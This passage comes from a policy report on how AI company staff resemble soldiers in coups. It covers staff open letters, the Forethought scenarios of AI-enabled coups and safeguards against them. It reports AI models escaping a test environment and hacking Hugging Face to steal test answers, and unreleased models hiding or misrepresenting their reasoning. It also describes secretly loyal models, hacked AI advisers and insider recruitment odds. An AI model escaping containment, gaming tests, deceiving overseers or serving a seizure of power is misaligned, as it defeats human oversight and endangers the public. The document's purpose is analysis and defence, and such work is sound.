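Accounts differ on what the companies were accepting. *Tech Workers Draw a Line* describes OpenAI's deal as including the same core safety restrictions Anthropic had wanted. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* says OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. If OpenAI got real restrictions, its staff's views may have been one reason, because Altman would have expected trouble over a deal without restrictions. But the Pentagon may also have been willing to give OpenAI terms it wouldn't give a company it was trying to punish.

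Anthropic's supporters then turned to other parts of the state. In early March, hundreds of tech workers asked the Pentagon to withdraw the designation and Congress to examine whether it was appropriate, according to AI News Hub's *Hundreds of Tech Workers Urge Pentagon, Congress* (2026). Anthropic sued, and more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting it, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). Dean was one of them. In early May, Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) still described the feud as unresolved.

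The staff had much less leverage over the Pentagon than OpenAI's staff had over their board in 2023. OpenAI's staff could threaten to quit, and the board needed them more than anything else. The Pentagon didn't employ the staff and could turn to another supplier, so they could hurt it only if several companies refused together. No one offered to compensate a company that lost government business by refusing.

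They were also defending an employer's decision against the state, although most of them worked for other companies. Chief executives and their staff can be on the same side in such a dispute. If the government had used the Defense Production Act, Anthropic's employees might have had to choose between a legal order and the company's own rules, but they had not faced that choice when the letters appeared.

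### Pacing the Frontier

By July, AI staff were asking the US government for help. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

The signers wrote that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the government to back international work on the tools and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers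 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Sutskever, who had left OpenAI in 2024. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language.

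The letter is weak evidence of what staff would do against their employers' wishes, because Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Even so, only a small minority of staff signed, as the table shows. The figures are approximate because the researcher Andrew Trask compiled them on the day the letter appeared, using LinkedIn for the number of employees. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints them.

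| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

Mowshowitz notes that a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed the letter. These researchers are more likely to be AI insiders, so the low overall percentages may understate support among the people most relevant to this report. Many employees who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter or never seen it.

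John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. This is the same idea as the public signal in Casper and Tyson's model of coups. A researcher who worried about the pace of progress might not have known how many people at rival companies shared that worry. After the statement, the researcher knew that over a thousand did, and that they knew it about each other.

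But common knowledge may not be enough to slow AI development. Officers facing a coordination problem want to act if enough others will, but Axios describes AI companies as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would prefer a joint slowdown to a race.

Suppose two companies each value a joint slowdown at 3 and a race between them at 1. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each company is then better off racing, whether the other slows (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). A letter announcing that both prefer the slowdown doesn't change this. If a government imposed a fine worth 2 on any company that raced, each would be better off slowing, whether the other slowed (3 instead of 2) or raced (0 instead of −1). The signers therefore have a good reason to ask for government help instead of just promising one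 another to slow down.

If a company prefers a joint slowdown to winning the race, it faces a coordination problem, and verified promises might be enough to solve it. Some executives may well have this preference. But they would need to know that their competitors were keeping their promises, and the signers wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the frontier.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the letter played down the risk that AI could destroy civilization. He complained that phrases such as "address emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or something much worse. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks this was right, since it let people with different views sign. The signers wanted the option to slow down, but because the wording is ambiguous, we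 don't know when they would use it or what they would do if their company refused.

The signers were appealing to a government that had recently been at odds with one of their companies. The Trump administration had also spent the previous two months restricting some of the strongest models, including two of Anthropic's that were unavailable for several weeks. Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he had talked to the White House about building the tools so that the government could use them later if needed. That is some sign of official interest, but it comes from Altman's side and isn't a government commitment.

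### Doubts about unreleased models

In November 2026, staff were expressing stronger concerns in private. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. Her sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it.

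Some of her sources thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives were out of touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the issue feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not deny in their replies to Mills that staff have these doubts. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work.

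Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, which is a lot for a news story, but her interviews weren't a survey. She doesn't say how many of them work at each company, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. So we can be fairly confident that some well-informed employees have serious doubts, but not that most employees share them.

The report may make it easier for staff to act together, because an employee with doubts now knows that colleagues share them, though not which colleagues or what they would be willing to do. The generals who disliked Carlos Prats in 1973 were in a similar position until he asked them to declare their support publicly and most refused. Nobody has publicly asked the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI a similar question about their unreleased models.

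Some staff and outside researchers are debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only. This could protect the public from misuse, but only AI insiders could then use the most powerful systems, and fewer people outside the companies could see what those systems can do.

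## Could outsiders recruit or legitimize AI insiders?

Signing an open letter is one of the mildest things an AI insider can do. Someone with access to a company's strongest models could also leak them, damage them or use them to seize power, and outsiders could encourage any of these acts. The acts differ greatly in how much harm they do and how many people are needed to carry them out.

| Act | What the insider does | Usually legal? | People needed |
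|---|---|---|---|
| Resigning | Leaves the company | Yes | One, though it takes many to put pressure on the company |
| Refusing an order | Stays but declines to do a task | Yes, though the company may fire them | One, or everyone else who could do the task |
| Lawful whistleblowing | Reports suspected wrongdoing to someone the law allows to receive the report | Yes | One |
| Unauthorized disclosure | Gives secrets to someone with no right to them | No | One |
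| Sabotage | Secretly damages a model, its training or the systems around it | No | One or a few |
| Taking power | Uses the company's models to gain control of the company or the state | No | Many at present, perhaps very few later |

Giving a journalist a worrying test result and giving a foreign government a model's weights may both be unauthorized disclosures by an employee, but the second is far more dangerous. Sabotage can have a good motive, such as stopping a model the saboteur believes is unsafe, but because it is secret, nobody else can correct the saboteur's mistakes.

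Only taking power resembles a coup. Even that would be a coup attempt only if someone inside the state apparatus took part.

### Refusing orders and seizing power

On November 18, 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies posted a 90-second video addressed to people still serving. They said service members could refuse illegal orders, and then said they must refuse them. According to PolitiFact's transcript, they added, "know that we have your back."

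They didn't name an order. Senator Elissa Slotkin, who organized the video, said troops had raised concerns with her about the legality of strikes on boats accused of carrying drugs. But she said she wasn't aware of anything illegal that President Trump had ordered, according to FactCheck.org's *Experts Say Democratic Video Not ‘Seditious,’ as Trump Claims*.

A soldier who refuses an illegal order does less than the president wanted and leaves him in office. Chile's deputies asked for something quite different in their 1973 resolution, because the commanders could hardly do what it called their duty without taking power from the president.

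Trump nevertheless called the video sedition, "punishable by DEATH". The White House insisted that he had never issued an illegal order, and quoted his adviser Stephen Miller calling the video insurrection. Republican Senator Eric Schmitt in effect accused the lawmakers of inviting a coup when he said they were "calling on the Military and Intelligence Community to intervene" (Reader Supported News, *Democratic Lawmakers Tell Military to Refuse Illegal Orders*).

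The video didn't ask anyone to break the law, and legal experts told FactCheck.org that it wasn't sedition, which involves trying to overthrow the government by force. The law professor Brenner Fissell added that the Supreme Court lets the government punish such speech only when the speaker intends to cause immediate lawbreaking and is likely to succeed.

A stronger criticism of the lawmakers' message is that it was vague. The Manual for Courts-Martial presumes that orders are lawful, except for "patently illegal" ones such as an order to commit a crime, according to FIRE, a free-speech group. Soldiers who refuse an order that turns out to be lawful can be prosecuted. *When Lawmakers Lecture the Military* (2025), an article on Military.com, accepts that the lawmakers had the law right but argues that the standard is narrow and that their presentation invited misunderstanding. That seems fair,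 since a soldier with doubts about a deployment could have concluded that the law allowed more refusals than it does.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further by censuring one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and moving to reduce his retirement rank. Hegseth said Kelly had "counseled disobedience to lawful orders", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon attempt to reduce Mark Kelly’s retired military rank*. A judge blocked the punishment in February, and the government appealed.

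At a hearing in May, two of the three appeal judges saw no such advice in the video, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. The third, Karen Henderson, also considered Kelly's other statements. Reason (2026) reports that she said his criticism of Trump's use of the National Guard had no meaning other than to stop the deployment. On this view, a politician can call an order illegal in one speech, tell soldiers to refuse illegal orders in another, and leave them to make the connection.

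People do sometimes communicate this way. Chile's deputies never explicitly asked for a coup, but they wrote less than two months after a tank revolt. No such revolt preceded the American video, and criticizing a deployment is an ordinary part of a senator's job. Henderson's reading would make it hard for any senator to criticize a deployment and also explain military law.

But refusals can help someone seize power, whatever the people who called for them intended. In Madagascar, the colonel who urged other forces to refuse orders to shoot protesters took power three days later. When units publicly refuse an order, every officer learns that the president may no longer be able to count on the army.

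A politician could more safely tell AI staff to refuse illegal orders. The Bulwark's *What Americans Should Understand About the Military Disobeying Illegal Orders* stresses that the law already forbids soldiers from doing some things and that officers' oaths commit them to the Constitution. AI staff swear no comparable oath, but refusing even a lawful instruction from their manager isn't usually a crime, and the worst their employer can normally do is fire them.

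### What might move an AI insider

The evidence on how civilians influence plotters is about soldiers, so applying it to AI insiders is an extrapolation. How well it applies also depends on what an outsider wants the insiders to do.

A public signal helps when people want to act only if enough others will. Mass resignations and refusals fit that description, but a leak does not, because one person can carry it out. Employees would also have to learn something about their colleagues from the signal. If ten thousand people protested outside a company's offices, employees would learn that the public is angry, but little about whether the researchers inside are prepared to quit. They would learn much more from a letter signed by several hundred employees, so outsiders who want to influence AI staff may do better to organize a letter than a march.

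Promises of protection matter even when someone is acting alone, but only if whoever makes them can keep them. The six lawmakers promised troops their support, but within weeks the FBI was trying to interview the lawmakers themselves. Microsoft's promise of jobs to OpenAI's staff in 2023 was worth much more because Microsoft could afford to hire them all. For an illegal act, the most valuable promise would probably come from a president, who can pardon federal crimes and award contracts. Insiders who break the law for the government may therefore have better protection than those who break it to stop the government.

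Direct recruitment is risky because the person approached may report it. Suppose an outsider approaches AI insiders one at a time, and each has a 10 percent chance of agreeing, a 20 percent chance of reporting the approach, and a 70 percent chance of doing nothing. The chance that somebody agrees before anybody reports is 10/30, or one in three. If the plan needs three insiders, the outsider has to succeed three times in a row, and the chance falls to 1/27, or less than 4 percent.

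These figures are invented and assume the outsider is choosing almost at random. Akram al-Hawrani did much better in Syria because he recruited officers who already belonged to his movement. If 30 percent of the people approached would agree and only 5 percent would report the approach, the chance of recruiting three rises to about 63 percent. An outsider who shares an ideology with a group of AI insiders is therefore much more dangerous than a stranger.

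Outsiders could bribe one employee who is in debt or feels badly treated to leak information. Bribing a whole team would be harder, since many AI researchers are well paid and own shares they would lose. Employees' financial stake in the company can also tie them to its leader, as it probably did at OpenAI in 2023. Outsiders may achieve more by funding legal defense, or jobs for people who resign, because this makes lawful acts less costly for employees and can be done openly.

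Outsiders could endorse an insider's actions afterward. A leaker might hope for a sympathetic jury or a later president's pardon, but an insider who had helped to seize power would need officials across the country to obey the new rulers. Approval from a court, a legislature or a respected public figure could persuade them, as Mohamed ElBaradei's support helped Sisi. But nobody can guarantee that approval in advance, and an insider who expects it may be as mistaken as Colonel Souper was about his fellow officers.

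### If AI replaces the people a coup needs

A plan that needs three insiders is hard to carry out because any of them can refuse or report it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has always been an important check on power. AI systems that replaced these people might follow such orders.

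The three researchers use "coup" more broadly than Powell and Thyne do, to include plots by a company's chief executive who holds no post in the state. They describe three dangers of AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, hacking and political strategy.

The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Suppose an army facing a foreign threat hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. Its developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when they conflict. If the head of state then gives an illegal order, some of the robots might follow it. Something similar could happen at an AI company whose systems follow any legal instruction, because building a hidden loyalty into the next model may not be illegal.

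AI could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive who had replaced most of the company's researchers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, which might eventually run the army's weapons. In April 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model unnoticed, partly because it would take a lot of technical work. Automating AI research would make it easier, since AI would do the work and fewer people could notice.

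The third danger is exclusive access. Companies may decide that their strongest models are too dangerous to release, and then limit even which of their own staff can use them. A chief executive or a president might still insist on using them without monitoring. That person would have a large advantage over everyone else in planning and hacking, and outsiders might not know how capable the models were.

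The three can reinforce each other, because someone with exclusive access could use it to create secret loyalties that nobody else has the tools to find. A plotter also wouldn't need to control every weapon, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, which involves no robots, most officers have come to rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it to tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded, which lets the plotters control what each officer believes about the others. This is what Naunihal Singh calls "making a fact", but through an AI adviser instead of a radio station.

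The argument shows how such a coup could happen, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely one is. It relies on invented scenarios, with no past cases to check them against. The scenarios require AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, and some also require armies to hand over much of their force to machines. AI that capable now looks closer, judging by what AI staff wrote in *Pacing the Frontier*, but governments can still refuse to hand over that force.

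Forethought's argument, combined with the research on coups, suggests that crowds may become less important to plotters. Officers have to guess what their colleagues will do, and a crowd can help them coordinate. AI systems that obey one person don't have to guess, so a plotter who commands enough of them doesn't need a crowd for this purpose.

Crowds would also find it harder to stop a ruler with loyal machines, which would repress protesters even when human soldiers would refuse. Forethought adds that strikes might no longer work if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

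Civilians would still matter for legitimacy. A new ruler would want foreign governments to recognize the regime and trade with it, and would need the remaining human officials to keep working. This need might fade, since a ruler with enough AI could eventually replace even close allies.

Civilians might have the most influence before a coup, when a government decides whose orders its AI systems will follow. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president demands that government AI put his directives first, with only minimal legal checks, and the courts allow it. Voters could support this without asking anyone to break the law, and those who find the other party's rule intolerable may well do so, just as polarized citizens often tolerate other abuses by their own side.

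If a chief executive alone controls the strongest models, an outsider who wants to misuse them, such as a president, might need to recruit only the chief executive. In the recruitment example, this raises the chance of success with strangers from 1/27 to 1/3.

### How far AI staff resemble soldiers

The most obvious problem with the comparison is that AI staff command no troops. Even a researcher with access to the best model in the world can't surround a parliament or arrest anyone, so for now an AI insider who wanted to take over a state would need allies in its army, police or civil service. An officer or official already planning a coup might also recruit an insider to help with hacking or propaganda, and that would be a coup attempt in the ordinary sense.

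AI staff can also leave. An officer who walks away during a crisis may face a court-martial, whereas an engineer who objects to a project can find another job. Unhappy staff are therefore less likely to stay and turn to sabotage. But the people with the strongest objections may leave first, and they lose their access when they go. The company could then have fewer employees willing to refuse an illegal order or report a secret project. The threat of leaving also works only while the company needs its staff. OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 when employees threatened to leave, but a board whose AI could do most of the work might accept their departure.

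The effect of insiders' small numbers is less clear. An army has thousands of officers, while the people who can access a company's model weights may be a small fraction of its staff. A company can watch a small group more closely, and the group's members are more likely to notice a colleague behaving strangely. But an outsider has fewer people to identify and persuade. Members of a small group can also coordinate without a public signal, because they can talk to one another. On balance, small numbers probably make open collective action easier, and make secret plots easier only where one or two people can act without anyone else's approval.

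The hardest case is when the company or the state is itself breaking the law. An engineer who refuses to help with an illegal surveillance program is defending the constitution and is clearly not taking a step toward a coup. But officers who overthrow governments often claim to be defending the constitution too, as Chile's did in 1973.

An insider's actions are a more useful guide than the reason they give. Someone who refuses, resigns or reports to a regulator leaves courts, legislators or voters to decide what happens next. A saboteur makes that decision for everyone else, and someone who takes power also keeps control of later decisions. The insider may be right about the company in any of these cases, but if they are wrong, others can overrule them only when they have refused, resigned or reported.

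Kori Schake, a defense scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, takes a stricter view of what soldiers should do. In a Lawfare article written before the lawmakers' video, she argued that the military should stay inert when the constitution is under assault and leave courts and legislators to check the president. She thinks the answer to orders that are lawful but bad for democracy is to make them unlawful.

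This is a good rule for soldiers, because an army that chooses which lawful orders to follow has in effect become the government. It is less persuasive for AI staff, who can turn down lawful work on moral grounds without threatening civilian control. But if a few companies supplied systems that the state couldn't function without, their staff could paralyze an elected government by refusing to work, and Schake's argument would apply to them with more force.

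### Recruitment as a pretext

Governments sometimes invent coup plots to justify repression. A government or company that worries about AI insiders could easily do the same, or mistake criticism for a plot.

Such an accusation can lead to an attempted prosecution, as it did after the lawmakers' video. Besides the FBI's approaches to all six and the Pentagon's action against Kelly, prosecutors asked a grand jury in Washington to approve charges. The grand jury declined in February 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *Trump's 'Seditious Six' prosecution post and the lawmakers' replies* (2026). On November 12, Trump asked on social media whether the six would ever face prosecution, and the Justice Department wouldn't say whether it would seek charges again.

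Kelly accused Hegseth of filing the appeal to "silence dissent", according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the ruling in Kelly's favor cast doubt on the military's ability to maintain discipline, News From The States reports. Armies do need discipline, because they can't function if everyone debates every order. But that doesn't justify punishing a senator for accurately stating military law, and AI companies have a much weaker claim than armies to their employees' obedience.

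Slotkin (2026), in *It’s been 1-year since we made a 90-second video*, wrote that the six stood behind what they had said. But members of Congress have lawyers, colleagues and an audience. An engineer with less support who saw what happened to the six might reasonably decide to say nothing.

An AI company could use the fear of recruitment to justify investigating employees who talk to journalists, legislators or unions, or to treat everyone who signs an open letter as a suspect. That would be unfair and probably poor security, since anyone planning to steal a model has good reason not to sign. The state can misuse security labels in a similar way, as the Pentagon arguably did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

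Companies could reduce this danger by investigating what employees do with models and weights rather than what they say about company policy. An attempt to copy weights without permission deserves an investigation whatever the employee thinks of the company. If companies also punish open criticism, some employees who would have complained lawfully may conclude that leaking is their only option.

### Safeguards

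Most of the technical safeguards Forethought proposes are meant to stop leaders from misusing AI, but they would also make it harder for outsiders to recruit staff.

Forethought recommends secure channels for whistleblowers and protection from retaliation, in case other forms of transparency fail. These would give worried employees a lawful alternative to leaking or sabotage, and would also make recruitment riskier. If the chance that an employee reports a recruitment attempt rises from 20 to 40 percent in the earlier example, the chance of recruiting one insider falls from one in three to one in five, and the chance of recruiting three falls below 1 percent.

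A reporting channel fails if it leads back to the person accused. An employee who suspects the chief executive needs to reach someone outside the company, and one who suspects the president needs to reach someone outside the executive branch. Forethought wants information about powerful models to go to several groups, including independent auditors and legislators from all major parties. It would make sense for employees to be able to report to these groups too. Employees may also need confidential legal advice before they report anything. Slotkin said troops with doubts could consult a military lawyer, and AI staff could use a similar service.

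Companies can require several people to approve access to a model that lacks its usual safeguards, divide development between teams, and have more than one person review the code. An outsider would then have to recruit several insiders instead of one. Forethought says the rules must also apply to senior executives, because they are most able to demand an exception.

Requiring several people to approve a sensitive action offers little protection if they all owe their jobs to the same person or belong to the same movement. It offers even less if the company replaces them with copies of one AI system. The approvers should therefore answer to different bosses, and at least some should be human.

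Auditors can look for hidden loyalties in a model, and Forethought wants them to have access to its internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. A company can also record a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training and keep copies of it in several safe places. If the weights later stop matching the fingerprint, someone has altered the model. Comparing fingerprints can't detect a loyalty that someone added during training, and auditors may miss it too if the company's AI is much more capable than the auditors' own.

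Protecting a model from theft can conflict with keeping power dispersed. Restricting access leaves fewer employees for a spy to recruit, but also fewer who can tell what the model does or object to how the leaders use it. Forethought thinks sole access by one actor is the most dangerous arrangement. It recommends that several trusted parties who can monitor one another share many of the capabilities that are too risky to release. For the same reason, people outside a company should be able to test any future models it keeps for internal use only.

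A determined leader might remove all these safeguards before trying to take power. Forethought replies that a government can't unilaterally rewrite a company's terms of service, and that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if an easy chance came up. The reply about opportunists is plausible, since making a coup harder should deter someone who hasn't yet decided to attempt one. The point about contracts is weaker, given how hard the US government pressed Anthropic to change its terms in 2026.

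According to a Lawfare podcast by Voss, Schake and colleagues (2025), Schake and Carrie Lee, both specialists on civil–military relations, agree that the military shouldn't have to solve the country's political problems. AI staff shouldn't have to either. Legislators who fear what a president might do with AI can pass laws on whose orders government AI systems follow, instead of hoping that an engineer will block an order. If they do appeal to insiders, they can say which act they think is illegal and where to get legal advice, and make clear that they are asking people only to refuse. Leaders can also help by not calling every refusal sedition.

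But politicians are most tempted to recruit insiders when they can't get their way by the rules, as in Chile and Thailand. Legislators who think they will never have a majority again are unlikely to count on passing a law.
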